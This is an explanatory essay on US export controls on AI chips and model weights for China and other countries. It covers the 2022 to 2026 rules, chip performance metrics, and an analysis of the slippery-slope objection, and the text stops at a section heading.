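# Restrictions on high-end AI chips for China, and the objection that each restriction leads to a wider one

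## AI chips, export licences and the slippery-slope objection

Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a government licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to China. An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that does the large matrix calculations behind AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of them. As of late 2026, Congress is close to banning outright the sale to China of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, one of the company's top products.

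Supporters of these measures want to slow Chinese military and commercial AI by limiting the country's compute, the amount of calculation available to train or run models. Critics raise several objections, including a slippery-slope argument that each restriction starts as a limited precaution and then grows to cover more chips, countries and uses, until the government decides who may own a chip at all.

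### Why AI takes so many chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers until the model predicts its training data well. Almost all of the work of training a model, and of answering users' questions afterwards, consists of multiplying grids of numbers (matrices) and adding up the results. GPUs suit this work because they do many multiplications at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes Tensor Cores, the special circuits that Nvidia added in 2017. Each first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock.

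A single chip is far too slow to train the largest AI models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 training operations, above which regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would take about 320 years to reach the threshold, and 10,000 would take about twelve days. Real runs take longer because no cluster works at its peak rate for long.

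Demand for computing has also grown faster than chip speeds. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years, and they cite estimates that the computing demand of large models doubles every six to ten months. Developers make up much of the difference by buying more chips. A state-of-the-art data centre has up to 100,000 GPUs and costs billions of dollars, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, a review of the December 2024 controls by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

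An AI chip's performance depends on its memory as well as its calculation speed, because the processor sits idle when memory is too slow to supply its data. AI chips therefore carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can pass large amounts of data to the processor each second. CSIS quotes an estimate that HBM makes up roughly half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip.

Ansari gives the usual reasons why governments that want to control AI regulate compute. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. A state can keep chips from a buyer, but it can hardly do the same with a published algorithm. Regulators can also count operations, though the count is a rough guide to what a model can do.

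### What a GB300 is, next to an H20, H100 or H200

US rules compare chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, gives the formula in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula doubles this figure because the industry counts each step as two operations. In practice, TPP is the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations a second, times the numbers' length in bits. A score of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If a chip works at several bit lengths, BIS uses the highest score.

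BIS also counts only "dense" arithmetic, whereas Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", which assume that at least two of every four numbers are zero and that the chip can skip them. Nvidia says this doubles the speed. Its H100 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity for the faster version of the chip. The dense speed is therefore 1,979 trillion, which gives a TPP of 15,832 (1,979 × 8). The 16-bit figure gives the same TPP. For the GB300, Nvidia lists 1,080,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations a second for a whole rack of 72 GPUs. That is 15,000 trillion per GPU, or a TPP of 60,000. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, rates its MI325X at about 2,615 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second.

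| Chip | Dense speed (trillion operations a second) | TPP | Memory | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 at 8 bits | about 2,370 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 at 8 bits | about 20,900 | 256 GB | 6.0 TB/s |
| Nvidia GB300, per GPU | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 288 GB | 8.0 TB/s |

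The table's GB300 figure is for a single GPU, although a GB300 is a module that joins Nvidia's Grace processor to one or more Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The score varies by version. Nvidia's eight-GPU DGX B300 system works out at about 54,000 per GPU, and the comparison in Del Sozzo and colleagues implies about 56,000. All of these scores are for 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 or 16 bits, the GB300's GPU scores about 40,000 because, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the Ultra version improved only 4-bit speed and memory over the previous Blackwell chip. On this measure, a GB300 GPU is therefore equivalent to between 2.5 and 3.8 H200s, depending on how much precision the work needs.

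TPP does not measure memory. The H100 and H200 have identical scores, yet Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a mid-sized language model, 1.9 times as fast. The H20, which Nvidia designed mainly for export under the US limits, has about 15% of the H100's TPP but larger and faster memory. Memory is often the bottleneck in answering users' requests, so the H20 is much better at this task than its score suggests.

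Prices are harder to establish, because Nvidia rarely publishes them and large customers negotiate. CSIS cites prices in the tens of thousands of dollars per chip. Estimates by Del Sozzo and colleagues imply that a B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU sold without the Grace processor, costs around 1.4 times as much as an H200 and 4.6 times as much as an H20. An H200 provides about twice as much TPP per dollar as an H20.

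### How an export licence works

Congress gave the executive branch its main authority over these exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to maintain the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of products whose export may need a licence. BIS created the entry for AI chips, 3A090, in October 2022 and rewrote it a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

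An exporter first checks whether the product meets the entry. In the February 2025 text, paragraph (a) covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and data-centre chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, so the density test covers small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. Paragraph (b) covers a band of weaker data-centre chips. Designers can work close to these limits, as the H20 shows. Its TPP is just below 2,400, where one part of paragraph (b) begins. Another part begins at 1,600 but covers only chips with a density of 3.2 or more, and the H20's large die (about 814 square millimetres) keeps its density near 2.9.

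The next check is the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and the most important here is D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. CSIS counted 24 of them in 2024, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules also cover groups D:1 and D:4, whose members raise national-security or missile concerns. The location of the buyer's headquarters matters too, so a seller needs a licence to supply a company headquartered in China even if it buys through a subsidiary in Vietnam. Exceptions exist for some fast chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as top gaming cards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) sets which exception applies, and whether the exporter must notify BIS first, according to the destination and the buyer's headquarters.

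Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over certain products made abroad with American technology or equipment. CSIS gives an example from 2020, when the first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips designed by the Chinese technology company Huawei, because TSMC's factories used American machines. A separate "de minimis" test covers foreign products that contain American parts, usually once those parts exceed 25% of the product's value.

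If the sale needs a licence, the outcome depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses applications unless there is a special reason to grant them. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application on stated conditions. As CSIS points out, the "bans" on chip sales to China that journalists describe are usually licence requirements with a presumption of denial. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing any threshold. It can do so quickly because the 2018 Act exempts its rules from the usual duty to publish a proposal and take comments first.

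An export licence controls the sale of a chip but little that happens afterwards. Ansari writes that the chip controls depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after it is sold and to detect diversion, the movement of a legally sold chip to a buyer or country for which the seller had no licence. The controls also depend on restricted companies being unable to get the same compute remotely, for instance by renting chips in another country's data centre. The controls themselves don't give officials the means to check use, detect diversion or prevent remote access.

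### How one restriction might lead to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh defines a slippery slope as any situation where a decision A, which a person might well favour, makes it materially more likely that other people will adopt B, which that person opposes. For example, A could be a licence requirement for the fastest chips, and B a limit on who may own them. Someone who favours A but opposes B has to weigh how good A is, how bad B is, and how likely A is to lead to B. Judging that likelihood requires identifying a mechanism by which A would lead to B. Volokh describes many such mechanisms, three of which fit export controls.

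A first rule can make the next one easier to adopt. Volokh's example is street cameras. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition and 60% want cameras with it, but 30% of each of the last two groups would vote against any cameras because of the cost. Cameras with face recognition then get 42% of the vote and fail, while plain cameras get 56% and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, cost is no longer an objection and face recognition passes with 60%, though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. In export control, the parts that are hard to set up are a legal definition of an AI chip, a unit for measuring it, compliance staff at the exporters and officials who know the products. All of these existed by late 2023, so BIS needed only to lower the threshold in 3A090 to restrict weaker chips.

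Rules also affect what people believe. Few voters or legislators have time to study chip exports, and many will reason that if the government restricts something, it is probably dangerous. Volokh calls this the is-ought heuristic. He cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents heard that Congress had enacted them. He conjectures, though he admits it is unproven, that the effect is strongest on complicated subjects where few people hold firm views. Performance density seems to be such a subject. He expects a weaker effect where the public regards a law as a deal for special interests.

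When people openly flout a mild rule, they also create pressure for a stricter one, which Volokh calls an enforcement need. His example is a ban on marijuana. Some voters would rather have no ban, but once there is one, they prefer strict enforcement to contempt for the law. In his example, any change needs 55% of the vote. A strict ban gets only 50% at first and fails, but a lightly enforced ban gets 60%, and the later move to strict enforcement also gets 60%. Chip controls look vulnerable to the same pressure, given the gaps that Ansari identifies. If a Chinese company can rent in Malaysia the chips it cannot buy, an official who never wanted broad controls may still decide that the narrow ones are pointless without a rule on rentals.

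Volokh's models fit this case imperfectly, because he wrote about voters, legislators and judges and notes that he did not look closely at administrative agencies, which have made most of the chip rules. BIS needs no supermajority, so its restrictions are easier both to adopt and to repeal. In the marijuana example, by contrast, the strict ban survives only because repeal cannot reach 55%. A statute is harder to undo than a BIS rule because repealing it takes another Act of Congress. The objection should therefore carry more weight against a bill that bars Blackwell sales than against a BIS rule with the same content.

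### When the argument is a fallacy

A slippery-slope argument is invalid if it concludes that a later step must follow merely because it could. It is only weak if it relies on the metaphor without explaining who would take the later step, or why. Volokh thinks arguments of this second kind deserve their bad reputation. If the argument gives a plausible mechanism and makes a modest claim about probability, it is an ordinary prediction that evidence can support or weaken.

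Pointing to a clear line between a first restriction and a wider one does not answer the slippery-slope objection, though defenders often do this and the line usually exists. A chip crossing a border is easy to tell apart from a chip in an American office, but the objector worries about where other people will draw the line later, under pressures that the first restriction may have helped to create. Rizzo and Whitman add in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* that steps in public policy usually require justification, so a slope involves a chain of reasons as well as a chain of acts. This suggests checking whether the reason for the first rule supports the second equally well. Keeping advanced compute from the Chinese military justifies licensing an H200 bound for Shanghai, and it justifies a rule on renting the same chip in Kuala Lumpur just as easily. It gives much less support to limits on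 what an American may own, so anyone who predicts such limits needs a further reason, such as a fear of theft or resale.

Volokh acknowledges that a first measure may make a wider one less likely, by mobilising opponents of the wider measure or by failing so visibly that people lose faith in the whole approach. Rejecting the first measure can also provoke a backlash that leads to the wider one.

The hardest problem is showing that one restriction caused the next. Volokh decided against building his article on historical cases because it is difficult to tell whether one decision caused a later one or the later one would have happened anyway. For chip restrictions, the obvious rival explanations are faster hardware, more capable models and worse relations between Washington and Beijing. Each could produce increasingly strict rules even if no rule influenced the next.

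### Precaution and escalation

A measure is precautionary when a government adopts it before anyone has shown that the harm it is meant to prevent occurs. The case for acting early is strongest when the harm would be grave and hard to undo, because proof may then come too late. Chip exports fit that description in one respect. They are hard to undo, because a buyer can run the chips for years and the seller has no ready way to take them back. The problem is that precaution has no natural end. If the harm never appears, supporters credit the measure and opponents say the danger was imaginary, and the evidence may not show who is right. If the harm seems closer, the obvious response is a stronger measure.

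A series of precautions escalates when later measures restrict products, places, uses or people that earlier ones did not, while the earlier ones stay in force. For the slippery-slope objection to hold, the earlier measures must also have helped cause the later ones. A long series does not necessarily escalate, because BIS often issues corrections and clarifications. Its February 2025 rule, for example, mainly corrected one row of a table.

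Fixed thresholds make escalation harder to judge. The threshold of 4,800 dates from 2022. The H100 scores a little over three times that, and the GB300 more than twelve times. An unchanged threshold therefore keeps Chinese buyers further behind the best American chips each year, and an official who raises it may only be restoring an earlier gap.

Four questions help to sort one kind of change from another, and they apply to bills and proposals as much as to rules in force:

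- **What did it restrict?** The answer has to cover chips, destinations and uses, and also the review policy, since a presumption of denial and case-by-case review can make very different rules out of the same threshold.
- **What prompted it?** If officials were closing a gap in an earlier rule, that is evidence of an enforcement need. A new chip or a new intelligence finding points to an outside cause.
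- **Who was newly bound?** A tighter limit on Chinese buyers who already needed a licensed seller is a smaller step than a first limit on buyers in Malaysia, or on owners in the United States.
- **Was it reversed?** A withdrawal counts against the objection, unless officials put something wider in its place.

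## The first performance limits, 2022 to 2023

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first limit on AI chips for China, entry 3A090, which took effect two weeks later. A chip needed a licence if it both scored 4,800 or more on the measure that BIS later named total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more. The data rate counted traffic in both directions but excluded traffic with the chip's own memory.

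The second condition, fast connections between chips, reflects how developers train large models. They split the work among thousands of chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results, so a fast chip with slow connections is idle part of the time. Because the limit covered only chips that met both conditions, it applied to those suited to large clusters and excluded fast chips that mostly work alone, such as gaming cards.

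Both limits closely match the specifications of Nvidia's A100, the company's main AI chip in the two years before the rule. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 4,992 (312 × 16), and the chip's links to other GPUs run at exactly 600 GB/s. The newer H100 exceeded both limits by a wide margin.

BIS justified the rule by saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and track its own citizens. It also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which the armed forces draw on civilian technology, made it hard to tell a harmless buyer from a military one. The limit therefore covered every buyer in China, and license applications for chips faced a presumption of denial. Outside China, the new entry added a license requirement only for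 a few countries under anti-terrorism controls, such as Iran and North Korea.

BIS put the rule into force before taking comments. One question it asked was whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted for these chips, so officials were already considering a different limit when they published this one.

### The A800 and H800

The limit applied only to chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia avoided it by slowing the connections and leaving the processing speed alone. By November 2022 it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 whose links ran at 400 GB/s. In 2023 it added the H800, an H100 with its links cut from 900 GB/s to 400. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the chips inside as basically identical to the restricted ones. The H800 also had slower 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but very little for training AI models.

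The A800 thus had the same TPP as the A100, 4,992, but sold without a licence because its link speed of 400 GB/s was below the 600 GB/s limit. The H800's TPP of 15,832 was more than three times the TPP limit. Slower links make training somewhat less efficient, but developers can reduce how much the chips need to communicate, as the Chinese company DeepSeek later did with a few thousand H800s. BIS concluded in 2023 that chips the limits did not cover could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

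### The October 2023 rewrite

BIS announced its revision on 17 October 2023. As the National Law Review noted, the revision removed the data-exchange condition from 3A090. BIS wrote in one of its replies to commenters that it was keeping the condition, but the text of the entry does not include it. From then on, a TPP of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a data-centre chip under the licence requirement. The A800, at 4,992, exceeded that threshold, and its slower links no longer exempted it.

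BIS also rewrote the performance calculation. Commenters had complained that the 2022 text did not define the "operations" it counted, so two engineers could score the same chip differently. The new formula counts multiply-and-add steps.

Removing the data-exchange condition alone would have left a way round the limit. A designer could have cut an A100 in half, giving each half a score of 2,496, well below 4,800, and a buyer could have ordered twice as many. The Bureau of Industry and Security added the performance-density test to prevent this. The A100's die covers 826 square millimetres, so its density is about 6.04 (4,992 / 826). Halving the chip halves both its score and its area, so the density stays the same. Each half would still exceed the test's limits, a TPP of 1,600 and a density of 5.92, and so need a licence. Quarters would each score 1,248 and escape the test, but the buyer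 would need four chips for every A100 and many more connections between them.

The weaker band in paragraph (b) of the entry covers chips that are slower or less dense. BIS created an exception for these chips called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), which let exporters sell them to China after giving notice, unless officials objected. The table applies both rules to several Nvidia chips, using the company's published speeds.

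| Chip | TPP | Links to other GPUs | Density | Sale to China, 2022 rule | Sale to China, 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 6.0 | No licence | Licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 19.4 | Licence | Licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 19.4 | No licence | Licence |
| L40 | 2,896 | None | 4.8 | No licence | Notice |
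| L4 | 1,940 | None | 6.6 | No licence | Licence |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | None | 8.7 | No licence | Notice |

The link speeds leave out each chip's ordinary connection to the rest of the computer. Including it would add 64 or 128 GB/s and change none of the results.

The density test can cover even small, low-power cards, as the L4 row shows. The L4 has about 40% of the A100's score, and Nvidia sold it worldwide, mainly for video and for running trained models. It needed a licence because it packed that performance into a die of about 294 square millimetres.

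The rewrite also covered many more countries. Citing reports that Chinese companies were buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad, BIS extended the licence requirement to its country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners, and to companies headquartered in a D:5 country wherever they operate. TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) put the number at more than 40 countries and regions. Nvidia (2023) named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among them in a filing to investors on the day of the announcement. BIS treated most buyers outside D:5 more leniently than buyers in China, adopting a presumption of approval under which sellers had to apply for a licence but could expect to get one.

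The rule was due to take effect on 17 November. Fortune (2023) cited a report that Nvidia was trying to deliver some of its 2024 orders to China before then. On 23 October the government told the company that the limits applied immediately to its data-centre products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). BIS had argued in the rule that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

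### The RTX 4090

Nvidia released the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, five days after BIS announced the 2022 limit. Its published speed of about 660 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second gives a TPP of roughly 5,285. The card has no direct links to other GPUs, so the 2022 rule did not cover it. Once BIS dropped the data-exchange condition, the card was over the limit for military-relevant chips, even though it was sold in ordinary computer shops.

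Advances in hardware widened the restrictions as much as the redrafting did. The RTX 3090, Nvidia's top gaming card of 2020, scores about 2,270. Its successor scores more than twice that, while the limit stayed at 4,800.

BIS had foreseen part of this. It exempted chips that sellers neither design nor market for data centres, so that the new density limits would not gradually take in consumer products. But the exemption applied only below 4,800. A gaming card above that score fell under the NAC exception instead, which meant the following for a sale to China:

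1. The exporter needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment under it.
2. BIS and other agencies had 25 days to review the notice.
3. If nobody objected, the exporter received a confirmation number and could ship. If officials did object, the exporter could not use the exception and had to apply for a licence.

The exception did not cover military buyers in any country. Exporters could use it without giving notice when selling to civilian buyers in countries such as Vietnam or Saudi Arabia. News reports of a "ban" on the RTX 4090 therefore overstated the rule. The card was also not on the list of products that the government restricted immediately on 23 October.

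Nvidia still chose to make a slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which it launched at the end of 2023 with 14,592 processing cores instead of 16,384. At the same clock speed, that gives a TPP of about 4,700, low enough for the exemption, so Nvidia could sell the card without notifying anyone. Chinese gamers lost a modest amount of computing speed, about a ninth of the original's.

The exemption relies on a fixed number, and gaming cards keep getting faster. The RTX 5090, released in 2025, scores about 6,700, so the limit applied to it without any new decision by BIS.

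### High-bandwidth memory, December 2024

The 2022 and 2023 limits applied to processors. Chinese companies could still buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need, and use it with processors they designed themselves. Huawei bought most of its supply from Samsung, according to CSIS. In December 2024 BIS blocked most of this trade, using the foreign direct product rule to cover Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean companies that dominate the market along with Micron of the United States.

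The measure is again a density, the memory's bandwidth in GB/s divided by its area in square millimetres. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the limit in 3A090 as 2. According to CSIS, the country-wide prohibition applies above 3.3, with a presumption of denial. Below that, a seller can still supply a Chinese customer directly, provided the customer does not use the memory for AI or build it into AI chips. In practice, this leaves China with HBM2, a standard from 2016, and cuts off newer HBM.

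### The "small yard"

In speeches in the autumn of 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the policy with the slogan "small yard, high fence", meaning that the government would protect few technologies but protect them strongly. He also gave up an older policy of staying a couple of generations ahead of China and said that the United States should keep "as large a lead as possible". That goal is in tension with a small yard, which suggests a short and stable list, because officials who want the largest possible lead have a reason to tighten the list whenever China catches up.

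A member of Congress, commenting on the 2022 rule, passed on a constituent's view that it was overly broad and would hand sales to foreign competitors. BIS replied that it intended the controls to be as focused as possible. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, makes the fullest version of the complaint in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* (2026). He argues that the "yard" of restricted technologies grew to include whole supply chains. He writes that officials "changed the goalposts" in October 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips to meet their limits, and did so again later with the H20.

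BIS described the same events as repairs to the 2022 rule. It said the 2023 rule would achieve the same objectives more effectively, and called the density test a means "to prevent technical workarounds". CSIS likewise finds that the 2022, 2023 and 2024 controls share three purposes: to deny China advanced AI chips, to stop it from making or finding substitutes, and to let American companies keep selling less advanced products there.

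The official account is convincing for the A800 and H800. BIS kept the same speed limit but removed a condition that had allowed Nvidia to sell China a chip with three times the permitted score. Anyone who supported the 2022 rule for its stated reasons had the same reasons to support closing that gap. Nvidia had obeyed the rule as written, so its customers could fairly complain about lost orders, but the loss does not show that officials had adopted a new aim.

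The 2023 rule did more than close that gap. If BIS had only deleted the data-exchange condition, Chinese buyers could still have bought any chip scoring just under 4,800. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip with that score avoids both licence and notice only if its density is below 1.6, which requires about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, more than three times the area of an H100. The practical ceiling for a single-die chip is near 2,400. The best chip China could freely buy went from the H800, which scores 15,832, to the H20, which scores about 2,370. Roughly the first four-fifths of that drop restored the limit BIS had announced in 2022, and the rest came from tightening it. The notice procedure softened the tightening for chips in between, such as the L40, but not for small, dense chips like the L4, which Nvidia had not designed to get round the controls.

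The restrictions also spread to more countries. In 2022 a seller could send an H100 to a hospital in Riyadh without a US license, but a year later it needed one. BIS's reason was still China, and the presumption of approval kept the burden fairly light, but the rule bound people who had no part in the original dispute. In 2023 BIS also asked cloud companies what checks on their customers it might require, which suggested that the controls could extend from selling chips to renting them out.

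The 2023 rule fits what Volokh calls an enforcement need, in which people openly avoid a rule and officials adopt a stricter one to stop them, so describing it as gap-closing does not refute the slippery-slope objection. Whether the 2022 rule led officials to the 2023 one depends on what they wanted at the start. Sullivan's speeches and the request for comments on a wider scope suggest that they already wanted to deny China the best AI hardware and had drafted the first limit badly. If so, they learned from the A800 where the limit failed, but their aim did not change. Outside events also encouraged a stricter rule. BIS cited a February 2023 intelligence assessment of China's progress in AI, and it discussed large AI models far more in its reasons for the 2023 rule than in those for the 2022 one.

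One of two complaints that Triolo's essay supports is that the "small yard" of restricted technologies was never small. He notes that Sullivan's speeches also named biotechnology, quantum computing and green technology as security concerns, and that the 2022 limits on chipmaking equipment started at a generation of logic chips that the industry no longer considered advanced. If so, some of the breadth that critics blame on later rules was there from the beginning. The memory controls fit this reading because, although HBM was a new product on the list, BIS had restricted chipmaking equipment since 2022 for the same purpose of keeping China from building its own advanced chips.

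He also complains that officials left their definitions unchanged while the industry advanced, so the restrictions came to cover more products without being rewritten. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are both evidence of this. BIS wrote in 2023 that fixed parameters might need re-evaluation over time, but the rule it announced in January 2025 kept the 4,800 threshold, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note.

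BIS eased some details in response to comments. It confirmed that the chip limits did not apply to network routers and switches, and it replaced a vague catch-all for other products with a list of nine specific entries. It did not lift the licence requirement for any data-centre chip that had needed a licence under the 2022 rule.

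## Worldwide licensing of chips and models, 2025 to 2026

At the end of 2024, an American company needed a licence to sell a data-centre AI chip to China and some 40 other countries, but it could ship unlimited numbers to an ordinary buyer in Poland or Brazil without one. BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Under the rule, sellers would need a licence to send such chips anywhere in the world, and developers would need one to send their most advanced models abroad.

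The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before companies had to comply with it. Officials then drafted a worldwide licensing system of their own and withdrew it in March 2026. Three months later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models, and the order stayed in force for 18 days.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

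The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, could keep buying chips almost freely. Buyers there had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to anyone outside the group, or rent any outsider enough of them to train one of the most advanced models. The strict existing rules for China and the other countries under an arms embargo did not change. The framework set quotas for every other country, a middle group that included NATO members such as Poland and Portugal.

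BIS measured the quotas in TPP, which until then had been a score for a single chip. It proposed to add up the TPP of the controlled chips licensed for a country and cap the total at 790 million through 2027. The law firm Perkins Coie's summary, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, puts this at roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. The table converts the main limits into H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, and GB300 GPUs, at 60,000 TPP each.

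| Limit in the middle group | TPP | In H100s | In GB300 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per customer per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 | about 450 |
| One country, total to the end of 2027 | 790 million | about 49,900 | about 13,200 |
| One country, after its government gives security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | about 99,800 | about 26,300 |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 | about 10,600 |
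| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 | about 84,400 |

A company in Brazil could have bought 1,000 H100s without a licence. It would have given the seller a certificate, the seller would have notified BIS, and the order would not have counted against Brazil's quota. For 10,000, the seller would have needed a licence, which BIS would normally have granted, and the order would have used a fifth of the quota. An order for 55,000 would have exceeded the quota. To get that many, the company could have applied to become a "validated end user" by meeting standards for the security of its buildings, networks and staff. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that each validated company would have its own allowance, separate from the country's.

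Large cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could seek a single approval to build data centres almost anywhere. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total in the United States. BIS was thus limiting where American companies put chips they owned and ran themselves.

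BIS described the quotas as a "logical extension" of its earlier controls, which had kept even small numbers of chips out of countries of concern. It now wanted to stop large clusters from being built where China might gain access to them. The argument rests on diversion, since a shell company can buy chips in any country that the licence rules don't cover. BIS cited such purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, as it had in 2023. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a CSIS analysis (Harithas 2025), gives a reason to expect more diversion. Companies build data centres where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and some of those governments are unreliable US partners and hard to insulate from China.

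BIS wrote that some risk of diversion remained even when a vetted buyer in an allied country took the chips. This is the best defence of a worldwide rule, but it has no obvious stopping point, because if any remaining risk justifies a licence, no country is safe enough to leave out. BIS accepted that logic when it required a licence for every destination and then exempted US allies, instead of leaving them out of the requirement.

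The risk of diversion also explains the licence better than it explains the quotas. A government worried only about chips being diverted to China could inspect Polish data centres and let Poland buy as many chips as it wanted. BIS went further and set the allowances for validated companies about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. That would have kept much of the world a generation behind the United States, even if no chips were diverted. BIS argued that large clusters should be built only where the risk of diversion or misuse was low. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that the rule would have kept much of the building of AI infrastructure in the United States and routed most purchases through a handful of American cloud companies.

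Earlier controls made the new one easy to write. BIS already had a foreign direct product rule for chips bound for certain country groups, and it replaced those groups' names with the word "worldwide". The definition of a controlled chip and the unit for the quotas also already existed, much as in Volokh's street camera example.

### Licences for model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and more easily remove its safeguards. The Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed-weight model, whose developer keeps them private, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold in the EU AI Act. Applications to export weights outside the allied countries faced a presumption of denial, although companies based in allied countries could use an exception for their own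 sites elsewhere. BIS also claimed authority over weights that foreign developers trained abroad on controlled chips.

The argument about diversion is stronger for model weights than for chips, because a thief can copy stolen weights without limit and nobody can get them back. BIS argued that even one such theft could give a terrorist group permanent access to all the model's capabilities.

The control was also precautionary. BIS acknowledged that developers already stored weaker models around the world, so a licence rule for those models would achieve nothing. It based the threshold on a forecast by government experts that the next generation of models would make serious attacks much easier.

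BIS built more limits into its control on model weights than into its control on chips. It exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stressed that the rule in no way inhibited such publication. BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since an adversary could download something better. The threshold for models would therefore have risen as open models improved, unlike the fixed threshold for chips. Foreign employees of American and allied companies could work with controlled weights without a licence. BIS put no new restriction on using a model over the internet, so a customer in Brazil could still use a model running in Virginia.

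### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told his enforcement officials not to enforce it. BIS promised a formal repeal and a replacement, but officials were still debating in July whether to write the replacement, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule*. More than a year after the announcement, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) described the rule as under a policy of non-enforcement.

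The reversal was nearly complete for buyers. BIS had started counting exports against the quotas in January, but nobody ever had to comply with the new licence requirements. The controls of 2022 to 2024 stayed in force, and concern about diversion remained. In the same announcement, BIS issued guidance on protecting supply chains and warned companies about letting Chinese developers use American chips to train their models. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after President Trump took office, the law firm Gibson Dunn had told clients that the motives behind the rule would continue to drive his officials.

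### The draft that counted in GB300s

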